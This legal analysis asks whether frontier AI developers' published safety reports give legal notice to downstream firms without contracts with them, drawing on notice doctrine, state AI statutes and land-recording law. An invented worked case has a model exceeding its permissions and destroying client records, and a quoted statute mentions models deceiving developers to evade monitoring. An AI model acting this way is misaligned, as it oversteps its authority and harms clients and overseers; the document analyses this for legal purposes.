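# Do public safety disclosures about frontier AI models give legal notice to firms that never dealt with the developer?

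## Who is downstream of a frontier model, and what does the law mean by notice?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model near the limit of what current systems can do. Only a few companies train such models. Far more businesses sell access to them, build them into software or alter them, and many of these have never signed anything with the company that trained the model. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety information about their models. Anyone can read this information, but the law does not necessarily treat everyone as having read it. Whether it does can decide who pays when a model causes damage.

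In law, a person has notice of a fact if they know it or are held responsible as though they knew it. Notice matters most between firms that have no contract with each other, because firms that do can agree on what counts as giving notice.

The developer is the firm that trained the model. A downstream firm is any reseller, integrator or fine-tuner that supplies or uses the model after release. A reseller supplies access to someone else's model without changing it. An integrator builds the model into its own product, such as a billing program with a built-in assistant. A fine-tuner changes how the model behaves by training it further. The deployer is whichever firm uses the model where it can affect other people, and it may also be an integrator or a fine-tuner.

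*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers a narrower group: firms that modify a model by fine-tuning, scaffolding (adding software around the model to extend what it can do) or similar means. It leaves out firms that use a model as it comes. Questions of notice should include those firms, because a firm that changes nothing can still miss a warning. But the paper identifies a practical difficulty that applies widely. A downstream firm may be unable to spot the risks of its own changes if it knows too little about the underlying model, and the developer is unlikely to foresee every change.

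### Three ways to have no contract with the developer

Privity is the direct contractual relation between two parties. Someone who buys a toaster from a shop is in privity with the shop, not the factory. English judges once required privity to sue at all. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Duty*, a man hurt by a defective mail coach lost his suit because the supplier had contracted only with the Postmaster-General. Baron Alderson thought the only safe rule was to confine recovery to those who enter into the contract. American courts dropped this requirement as a general rule for negligence long ago, but privity still settles whose terms and disclaimers a firm has accepted.

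**Buying through a reseller.** A firm can buy access from a reseller under the reseller's own contract and never deal with the developer. The big cloud marketplaces are resellers for only some of the models they offer. Amazon Bedrock, the marketplace run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many companies. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic and AI21 Labs sell their own models there, and a customer who uses one agrees to the seller's licence. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, with added terms that mostly point to licences posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A Bedrock customer who switches from Anthropic's Claude to Qwen is therefore buying from AWS instead of the developer, and any direct tie to Alibaba would have to come from the licence.

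A customer can enter these contracts without noticing. In October 2025, AWS stopped asking customers to activate models by hand (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). A customer now agrees to a third-party model's licence by using the model for the first time (AWS, *Request access to models*). AWS advises organisations that want to read the licence first to block the model until they have done so. Anthropic asks most first-time customers for a short description of their intended use, which gives it some idea of who they are.

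Google's marketplace is stricter. According to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*, a customer whose billing account belongs to a reseller that Anthropic prohibits cannot accept the terms or enable Claude. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cover services hosted by AWS and Google, so a customer can be in privity with Anthropic even though another company runs the servers. Privity has to be checked separately for each access path and, on a marketplace, for each model.

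Some firms buy a product that contains the model. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock let customers use Claude to power products for their own customers and end users. Those buyers deal with the integrator, the company that built Claude into the product. The integrator must tell them not to rely on factual statements in Claude's output without checking them, but that requirement does not cover Anthropic's safety report. Some integrators pass on more. The software vendor Hyland's *Third Party* (2026) terms make the models it supplies through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and the relevant third-party model terms, and link to both. Hyland's buyers can therefore reach the developer's terms through a link in their contract with Hyland.

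Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A fine-tuner may alter such a model and post the result. A firm that downloads the altered copy deals with the fine-tuner, if with anyone, and sees whatever description the fine-tuner wrote. The developer may have no record of the download and so nowhere to send a correction. Williams and colleagues add that a modification can unintentionally raise risk, and that the risk may be greater where the developer has released the weights.

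A contract can set its own rules for notice. Under Anthropic's Bedrock terms, in the August 2025 version that AWS reproduces, a formal notice takes effect only when the other side receives it, but changes to the terms can take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them. Customers have therefore agreed in advance that posting is enough for such changes. For a firm with no such contract, only the general law could give a posting the same effect.

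The contract also protects the developer by disclaiming warranties, excluding consequential losses (including lost data) and capping most other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI and found that all five already supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed warranties. A firm that has no contract with the developer gets no promise from it, but has not agreed to limit its claims either.

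### The grades of notice

A house purchase supplies an example of each grade.

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Awareness of the fact in a person's mind, or in the mind of someone whose knowledge counts as a firm's | The seller tells the buyer that the roof leaks |
| Reason to know | Possession of facts from which a reasonable person would infer the fact in question | The buyer sees wet stains on the ceiling and buckets in the attic |
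| Inquiry notice | Known facts that call for an investigation, which would have turned up the fact | The buyer finds strangers living in the house and never asks about their lease |
| Constructive notice | A rule of law that attributes notice whether or not the person knew or looked | An earlier deed to the land sits in the county records, unread by the buyer |

Courts have decided cases on the thin line between reason to know and inquiry notice. In *Doe v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), a case before the Supreme Court of California, two men alleged that a police officer had abused them as boys in a scouting programme. They were too late to sue the city and the Boy Scouts unless those bodies "knew or had reason to know, or [were] otherwise on notice" of unlawful sexual conduct by the officer. The men argued that the defendants knew of circumstances which, if investigated, would have exposed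 him. The court rejected this argument because reason to know depends on the facts already in the defendant's possession, not on what an investigation might have added. The test is whether a reasonable person would have inferred the further fact from those facts, or thought it probable enough to act on.

An integrator may know that a developer has published a safety report but not have opened it. Nobody can infer a report's contents from its existence, so under the *Doe* test the integrator has no reason to know what the report contains. The unresolved question is whether the report's existence would lead a prudent firm to read it. The integrator's position is different if its own logs show the model making changes without permission.

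The men in *Doe* also lost because the statute required notice of past unlawful sexual conduct by the officer in question, and general risk was not enough. They had alleged lax supervision, abuse by other officers and a good deal of improper behaviour by this one. The ruling interpreted one limitation statute and should not be applied directly to negligence, but it is still useful there to ask what exactly a party had notice of. A firm that knows AI models make mistakes does not know, just from that, that a particular model oversteps its permissions.

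Negligence law can impose liability on people who lack actual knowledge of a risk. In *John B. v. Superior Court*, a case about the transmission of HIV, the Supreme Court of California (2006) rejected the argument that only people who actually knew they were infected could be liable. The court said that "constructive knowledge" covers a range of mental states, from deliberate indifference to a high risk to merely being in a position where one should have known. It also worried that requiring actual knowledge would encourage people not to get tested. Such a requirement could similarly encourage firms not to open safety reports.

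"Should have known" is a stricter standard for a defendant than "reason to know." In *Buschlen v. Ford Motor Co* (1982), the Michigan Court of Appeals defined it as what a reasonably prudent person would find out while performing a duty to someone else. Where such a duty exists, a firm's failure to investigate can count against it even if none of the information it already had pointed to the fact in question.

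Legal sources classify notice inconsistently. Section 18 of California's Civil Code, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code*, divides all notice into actual and constructive. Section 19, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, treats inquiry notice as constructive, so a person who knows enough to make a prudent person inquire has constructive notice of what the inquiry might have revealed. Justia's dictionary entry *implied notice* classes the same idea as a type of actual notice. New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, in the New York State Senate's *Notice; Knowledge*, instead gives a person notice of a fact if they know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from the facts known to them at the time.

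The term "constructive notice" is best reserved for notice that requires no suspicious fact, because a public filing would have to give this kind of notice to affect a firm that knew nothing. Nolo's *constructive notice* entry calls it a fiction and gives the example of a summons printed in an approved newspaper, which counts as though someone had handed it to the defendant. Similarly, under the California provision in Justia's *Effect Of Recording, Or The Want Thereof* (2010), a properly recorded deed is constructive notice of its contents to later purchasers and mortgagees. In both cases, a legislature or a judge has chosen the place of publication and given publication there its legal effect. A developer cannot create that effect merely by posting a report on its own website.

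### Knowing, acting and being bound

People tend to conflate three questions when they use the word "notice": whether the law treats a firm as knowing a fact, whether the firm must act on it, and whether a term binds the firm.

Knowledge does not by itself create a duty. A passer-by who sees rotten steps in front of a stranger's house ordinarily has no duty to repair them, though the owner may. The limitation statute in *Doe* separated notice from duty by requiring a plaintiff to show both that the defendant had notice and that it then failed to take reasonable steps. In *John B.*, the Supreme Court of California likewise treated the existence of a duty as a question of law for the court, with foreseeable harm a crucial consideration but not the only one.

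Knowing a contract's terms is also different from agreeing to them. A neighbour who reads a tenant's lease learns that it forbids dogs, but is not bound by it and may keep a dog. A firm can also be bound by terms it does not know. On AWS's account of its marketplace, a company accepts a licence when one of its engineers first calls the model, even if nobody there has read it.

### A worked case

This case is invented. A developer sells hosted access to a model and also releases its weights. In a published report, the developer states that the model exceeded its permissions in 4% of test runs and advises that a person approve every change the model makes to records. A reseller sells access without passing on the report. An integrator buys access from the reseller, builds the model into a records service and lets it edit client records without approval. A client loses records worth $2 million.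 In a variant, the integrator instead uses a modified open-weight version that a fine-tuner distributes without the developer's warning.

The developer has a contract with the reseller, the reseller with the integrator, and the integrator with the client. Neither the integrator nor the client has a contract with the developer. At a 4% rate, an integrator running 50 jobs a day would expect about two to overstep if the rate carried over from testing to use. It might not carry over, and the fine-tuner's changes could raise or lower it.

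The most obvious party for the client to sue is the integrator, which is also the deployer. If the law treats the integrator as knowing the 4% figure, the negligence claim is stronger, because the integrator's decision not to require human approval for edits looks hard to defend. If not, the client can still argue that a careful firm would have found the report, or would have wanted a person to approve edits to valuable records regardless of any report. The fine-tuner is more exposed than the integrator on one point, because it worked directly from the developer's release and may well have read the warning it left out.

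If the client or the integrator sues the developer, the developer will answer that it published the danger and the precaution. Against a direct customer, it could rely first on liability exclusions and caps like those in Anthropic's terms. It has no such contract with the integrator or the client, so its defence depends much more on the publication. A client that sues both firms will want to argue that the report was public enough to alert the integrator but did too little to discharge the developer's duty. Both can be true, because a careful firm may be able to find a warning that still falls short of what the developer owed.

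A firm can know about a use restriction without being bound by it. The report in this case only advises human approval and doesn't make it a contractual term. Suppose the developer had also required approval in its terms of use. The reseller accepted those terms, so its contract would oblige it to comply. The integrator could have read the same terms on the developer's website without agreeing to them, so the developer would need some ground other than the integrator's knowledge to enforce the restriction against it.

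## What safety information must frontier developers publish or file?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to publish a short description of each new model, and larger developers must also publish how they handle catastrophic risk. All three states require incident reports to state officials. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed with them, but these lists won't describe how any model behaves. None of the three state laws clearly requires what the developer in the worked case published, which was a 4% failure rate and advice that a person approve every change.

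According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the third state to adopt the same core template. Only California's version is in force as of early December 2026, and the other two follow it closely.

### Which firms California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and suited to a wide range of tasks) trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish anything about risk, so a firm that builds on a smaller company's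 frontier model may find very little risk information.

Resellers and integrators fall outside the act unless they also train frontier models. Fine-tuners are a harder case because the count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Read alone, those words could mean that the original model's training compute counts toward a fine-tuner's total. But the definition of a frontier developer also requires that the person have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold of more than 10^26 operations. A firm that uses 10^23 operations to adapt someone else's model has used a thousandth of that amount, so the better reading is that it is not a frontier developer. A fine-tuner that itself uses more than 10^26 operations plainly is one.

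The text is harder to apply near the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a fine-tuner adds 2 × 10^25. The total passes the threshold, but neither firm has used enough compute on its own, so on the better reading the model has no frontier developer. The state's Attorney General could argue that the threshold is cumulative by definition and that the fine-tuner has therefore met it. That argument is stronger in Illinois, where the definition omits the words about what the person "has used." On New York's law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) places outside the definition firms that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other companies' models, but it does not list fine-tuning among those activities.

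Most fine-tuned models will reach users without their own transparency reports. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its model, but a fine-tuner that is not a frontier developer has no such duty. A firm that downloads the fine-tuned model can look up the original developer's report, but that report describes the model before it was fine-tuned.

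### What California developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write and follow a frontier AI framework and publish it on its website. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework applies to the developer's frontier models as a group. An integrator can use it to learn how the developer decides whether to release a model, but probably not how the released model will behave inside a records service.

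The transparency report concerns a particular model. The developer must publish it on its website before or at the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software counts as deployment, so the duty covers open-weight releases as well as hosted access. Every frontier developer must give:

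- its website address, and a way for a person to contact it
- the model's release date, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- the model's intended uses
- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for the model, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

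Intended uses and restrictions are the fields most likely to help a downstream firm, since they can concern everyday work. If the developer in the worked case had listed drafting and research as the intended uses, the integrator would have had some warning that unsupervised editing of client records departed from them. But the act does not specify how much detail is required, and a developer might well comply with a sentence about general business use. The restrictions field leaves out conditions that appear only in one customer's contract, and it does not clearly cover advice. The developer would have to include its recommendation of human approval there only if it had made approval a condition of use.

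Reports can also go out of date. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to revise a transparency report when it later discovers a fault in a model it has not changed. The developer must publish a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, and its own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. An integrator that checks the report a year after release could therefore find it unchanged, even if the developer has since discovered new faults.

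Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A reader may therefore know that a passage is missing without knowing its contents. A redaction about cybersecurity might lead a careful integrator to contact the developer using the details in the report, but the act does not require a reply.

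The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements. For every frontier developer, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A misleading claim about how often a model deletes records would usually fall outside the ban because it is not about catastrophic risk. The client or the integrator would then have to rely on the general law of misrepresentation.

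### What California developers report in confidence

The more revealing documents go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

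- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights without authority, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control over a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act. The office and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. That report might include the number of incidents in a year, but an integrator could not tell from it whether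 its own model was involved.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a downstream firm could report a failure even though it cannot read the developer's confidential filings. Those filings cannot plausibly put the firm on notice by themselves, because the firm has no right to see them and a reasonable investigation would not uncover them.

### New York's amended law

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, write that the amendment brought the law closer to California's and gave rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They report that the governor signed it on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article.

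According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended act again sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to make a filing before they operate in the state.

That filing covers a developer's identity, ownership and contacts, not the safety of its models. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which sets out section 1428 of the General Business Law, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the new office. The statement must give the company's identity and trading names, its principal address and its New York offices. A privately held company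 must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The statement also names three contacts, the first of whom answers inquiries from the office and other government bodies but has no duty to answer downstream firms.

Section 1428 does not require the developer to file its transparency report or its framework, or to name its models. The office may prescribe the statement's form and ask for more information, so a future rule could expand what the statement must include. But the office only has to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section does not settle whether outsiders can obtain the rest of a statement. A firm that checks the list will learn that a developer has filed, but filing is not evidence that the developer's models are safe or unsafe.

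Developers have no duty to file a statement under section 1428 before 1 January 2027. The Senate's text marks the section as effective on that date, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the same date for the whole article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also puts the start of enforcement in January 2027. Some press reports have had developers registering from November 2026. This may be because a developer already operating in New York needs a statement on file when the section takes effect, and so has good reason to prepare one in late 2026. Once the section is in effect, failure to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

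### Illinois and its public audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026 as *Public Act 104-0538*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. By that date, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statement has nearly the same contents as New York's, but developers must renew it annually. As in New York, the agency publishes only a list of filers. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework begins on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports sets no later start date, so it appears to apply from 2027, even though a large developer's risk summaries are supposed to follow from a framework that Illinois will not yet require. Those summaries must be machine-readable, so a downstream firm could in principle collect them with software, which would weaken the excuse that it uses too many models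 to keep up with their disclosures.

The main addition is an annual independent audit of a large developer's compliance with the act's publication and risk-management section. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must hire a third party to do the audit, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents, though the developer may insist on security measures such as inspection on its own premises.

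Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer has discretion over the redactions the law permits. Any unredacted report or auditor's working papers that the state receives are exempt from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act.

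If an auditor finds that a developer skipped assessments its framework called for, a downstream firm relying on that developer's summaries has reason to doubt them. But the audit concerns the developer's compliance, so a developer could pass and still sell a model that exceeds its permissions in 4% of runs.

The table sets out where each document goes.

| Document | Who writes it | Where it goes | Who can read it | Does it concern one model? |
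|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developer | Its own website | Anyone, subject to redactions | No, it covers the developer's frontier models generally |
| Transparency report | Frontier developer; only a large one adds risk summaries | Its own website, alone or within a system card | Anyone, subject to redactions | Yes |
| Summary of internal-use risk (California, Illinois) | Large developer | State emergency agency | State officials; exempt from public-records requests | Not necessarily |
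| Critical safety incident report (California, Illinois) | Frontier developer or a member of the public | State emergency agency; in Illinois developers also report to the Attorney General | State officials and bodies they share it with; exempt from public-records requests | Usually |
| Annual incident report (California, Illinois) | State emergency agency | Legislature and governor | Those recipients; incident information is anonymised and aggregated | No |
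| Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | Large developer | State office or agency | Officials; the state must publish only a list of filers | No |
| Audit report (Illinois) | Independent auditor | Developer's website, agency and Attorney General | Anyone, in redacted form | No, it covers the developer's compliance |

Of the disclosures in the table, only the transparency report both covers a single model and is open to everyone, and the developer hosts it. The government registers describe companies rather than individual models, so a downstream firm will not find an official public record of a model's known dangers in any of the three states.

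### Does any clause make publication notice to others?

No clause in SB 53, the Illinois act's AI provisions, or New York's section 1428 treats a downstream firm, or anyone else outside the developer, as knowing what a developer has published. A legislature can write such a rule expressly, as California did in its statute on recorded deeds, discussed earlier.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to give "clear notice" of whistleblower rights to employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer can keep a notice posted in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and make sure each employee acknowledges it. Illinois has a matching provision. Both acts specify who must receive this notice and how, but for the transparency report they specify only where it must be published. This makes it hard to argue that the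 drafters meant a web page to bind firms that had never looked at it.

California's legislative findings place no duty on readers of these reports, and a court would have to go well beyond the findings to create constructive notice. A client suing the integrator could still argue that the Legislature wanted people to read the reports, since the findings describe a need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, and section 5(b) of the act directs courts to construe it liberally. That is a fair argument about what a careful firm should do.

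### Enforcement and other legal duties

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalties cover failures to publish or report, prohibited misstatements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its required transparency report faces no civil penalty under that section. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's Attorney General can sue a large developer under the act for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois's act sets the same maximums and expressly denies any private right of action for violations.

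SB 53 lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation, but it gives no similar right to an integrator that relied on a missing or misleading report. If the developer in the worked case had published nothing, the state might collect a penalty, but the client would still bear its $2 million loss.

SB 53 preserves other law that may help the client. Section 5(c) makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other law and adds that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." A developer therefore cannot treat compliance as a safe harbour. Any stricter duties it had under negligence or product liability law before SB 53 still apply. The clause also says that the act does not relieve "any party" of other duties. That wording is broad enough to cover downstream firms, so an integrator cannot argue that the state has made safety the developer's job alone. Illinois has the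 same clause.

Section 5(c) also creates a difficulty for a developer that wants to use its report against firms it never dealt with. The developer might argue that SB 53 itself gives everyone constructive notice of the 4% figure, and that the integrator's claim must be reduced as a result. But the act would then limit a remedy the integrator already had, which section 5(c) appears to forbid. The developer would do better to argue under ordinary tort law that a reasonable integrator would have read the report, an argument that section 5(c) leaves open.

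### Why ordinary failures may go unmentioned

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Illinois uses the same definition.

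The client in the worked case lost $2 million, one five-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold. Most harms to a deployer's customers are this size or smaller, such as when a chatbot misquotes a refund policy or an assistant overwrites the wrong file. The required risk summaries can be complete and accurate without mentioning such harms.

A model that exceeds its permissions shows, on a small scale, the behaviour a developer would look for when assessing whether a model could escape control. A large developer might therefore test for it and include the rate among its results. But SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments and results, so a developer could reasonably write that the model showed no behaviour posing a catastrophic risk and leave out the 4%. That statement might even reassure an integrator. The law encourages developers to disclose more, in line with industry best practice,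 but doesn't require it. Developers will therefore decide whether to disclose much of the information that matters to a deployer.

### Federal preemption in late 2026

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, but so far no federal statute has done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. An executive order of December 2025 then directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in a March 2026 framework the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation impliedly preempts conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends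 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. A court could still rule for the administration, but when the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law, the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled.

The most direct threat to the three state laws has been a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the bill's targets. The bill would substitute similar federal duties, including transparency reports and redacted public audits. It would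 also create a public registry, though again one of developers.

According to the same summary, the bill would have preserved generally applicable laws and state rules on how deployers and users employ AI. If Congress had passed the July version, a developer's publication duties would have moved largely to federal law, but state law would still have governed an integrator's negligence.

Trahan has since changed course, releasing a new outline on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal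 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. Unless a court or the outgoing Congress acts first, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect as written on 1 January 2027.

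## When does property law treat a public record as notice to strangers?

None of the three state AI laws treats a published report as notice to firms that never read it, so a developer who wants that result will look for a precedent elsewhere. The best-known one is in land law. Florida's recording statute dates back to 1828, and every American state now has a similar one. Under these statutes, a buyer can lose land because of a recorded deed the buyer never saw. But the rule depends on an extensive public recording system, and courts often refuse to apply it where that system fails.

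### Selling the same plot twice

Suppose Olive sells a plot to Ann in March. In May she sells the same plot to Ben, who pays a fair price and has never heard of Ann. Olive disappears with both payments. Under older principles, Ann keeps the plot because Olive no longer owned it in May. Recording statutes make an exception for a bona fide purchaser, someone who pays value in good faith and without notice of the earlier sale.

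Ann can stop Ben from using that exception by recording her deed with the county recorder, an official who keeps copies of deeds and an index to them. Once her deed is in the index, Ben has constructive notice of it, so he no longer counts as a buyer without notice, even if he knows nothing about the deed. If Ann doesn't record it, Ben can win, though what he has to do depends on the state.

Florida has a notice statute. Under the Florida Statutes' *Conveyances and liens to be recorded* (2024), an unrecorded deed has no effect against a later buyer who pays value and has no notice of it. Ben is protected from Ann's claim as soon as he completes his purchase. California has a race-notice statute. Section 1214 of the California Civil Code protects a good-faith buyer only if that buyer's deed is "first duly recorded," so Ben must also record his deed before Ann records hers.

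| What happens | Florida (notice) | California (race-notice) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann records before Ben buys | Ann wins | Ann wins |
| Ben buys unaware of Ann and records before her | Ben wins | Ben wins |
| Ben buys unaware of Ann, but she records before him | Ben wins | Ann wins |
| Ben knows about Ann when he buys | Ann wins | Ann wins |

Ben does nothing wrong by failing to search the record, and he owes Ann no damages for it. But he loses the land and has to try to recover his money from Olive.

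### The wild deed

A large county may hold millions of documents, so buyers rely on the index to find deeds. Many recorders index deeds by the seller's and buyer's names. When Ben buys land from Olive, his searcher looks her up among the buyers to learn who sold to her, and does the same for each earlier owner. The searcher then checks what each owner, including Olive, sold while holding the land. The deeds linked this way form the chain of title. A recorded deed outside the chain is a "wild deed," and in most states with this kind of index it gives later buyers no constructive notice.

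An Alaskan case shows how harsh this can be on someone who recorded promptly. Grover Lowery was seeking title to five acres of federal land. In January 1970 he sold his interest to the Horvaths, who recorded their deed two days later. The government granted Lowery title in August 1973. He then sold the land again, to the Sabos, who recorded in December. The trial judge ruled for the Horvaths because their deed was already on record when the Sabos bought.

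Chief Justice Boochever (1976), in *Sabo v. Horvath*, reversed that ruling. A diligent searcher would look for sales by Lowery only from the date he obtained title, and would miss an earlier one. To find such deeds, buyers would have to search for sales by every past owner back to that person's birth or to the start of the records. The Horvaths could have recorded their deed again after Lowery obtained title, which was generally less of a burden than the longer search. Boochever admitted that the equities were close and that one side had to suffer an undeserved loss, but he wanted land sales to be simple and certain.

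In a Minnesota case, a recorded deed gave no notice because an earlier deed in the chain was not yet on record. Carrie Hoerger sold a Minneapolis lot to two dealers in April 1909, but they did not record their deed until 21 December 1910. In the meantime they sold the lot to the city's Board of Education, which recorded its deed in January 1910. Lucius Hughes, who held a deed from Hoerger herself, recorded it on 16 December 1910, five days before the dealers recorded theirs, and won. Bunn (1912) explained in *Board of Education v. Hughes* that the record showed a sale by dealers with no visible connection to the lot, and that a deed from an apparent stranger was no notice to Hughes.

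The fine-tuner in the worked case could create the same kind of gap by releasing its version under a new name without identifying the original model. A firm that downloads that version would have nothing to lead it to the developer's report, however prominently the developer displays it.

Section 1213 of the California Civil Code makes a deed notice "from the time it is filed with the recorder for record," but California courts have held for more than a century that notice begins only when the document is properly indexed. Aldrich (2011), in *First Bank v. East West Bank*, describes a case in which the recorder accepted a notice of a lawsuit over a property on 9 September 2004, a buyer completed the purchase on the 10th, and the recorder indexed the notice on the 14th. The buyer took the property free of the claim. In *First Bank* itself, the recorder stamped two lenders' documents 8:00 a.m.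 but indexed them a few hours apart. Neither lender had constructive notice of the other's loan, and the court gave them equal priority.

Computers may weaken the case for such strict rules. Reppy (2010), in *Some Issues Raised by Alaska's Recording Act*, questions *Sabo* and asks whether digitised records will lead the Alaskan court to widen the search it expects of buyers. A developer could similarly argue that a safety report on its website needs no official index because any search engine will find it in seconds. That is a reasonable point about the effort of searching, but it assumes that the searcher knows which model to look for. The argument also doesn't supply a statute like the one that made Ann's deed binding on Ben.

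### Facts that a buyer can see

Ann may win without recording if she moves in. A buyer who visits the plot and finds her furniture in the house is on inquiry notice of her claim. In many states a buyer who never visits is also on inquiry notice, because courts expect buyers to look at land before paying for it.

Documents can prompt an inquiry too. In the Minnesota case *Briggs v. Ripley*, a recorded deed identified a lot by its number on one plan of the town, but another plan numbered it differently. The deed also located the block by a survey post and nearby streets. The court held that the record gave notice of what a diligent person could have worked out from those details.

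A wild deed can still affect a buyer who actually finds it. According to LexPlug's *Miller v. Hennen*, a summary of a later Minnesota case, a stray recorded document does not automatically defeat a buyer's good faith, but it does require the buyer to investigate reasonably, and whether the buyer did enough is a question of fact. An integrator that finds a safety report for what looks like its own model is in a similar position, even if the report gives no notice to integrators that have never seen it.

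### Testing the conditions on other records

Four conditions recur in the land cases. First, a statute gives the record legal effect on people who have not read it. Second, the record concerns the property they are acquiring. Third, they can use an index to find the record for that property. Fourth, the purchase gives them an occasion to search, usually with enough time to do so and enough money at stake to make it worthwhile.

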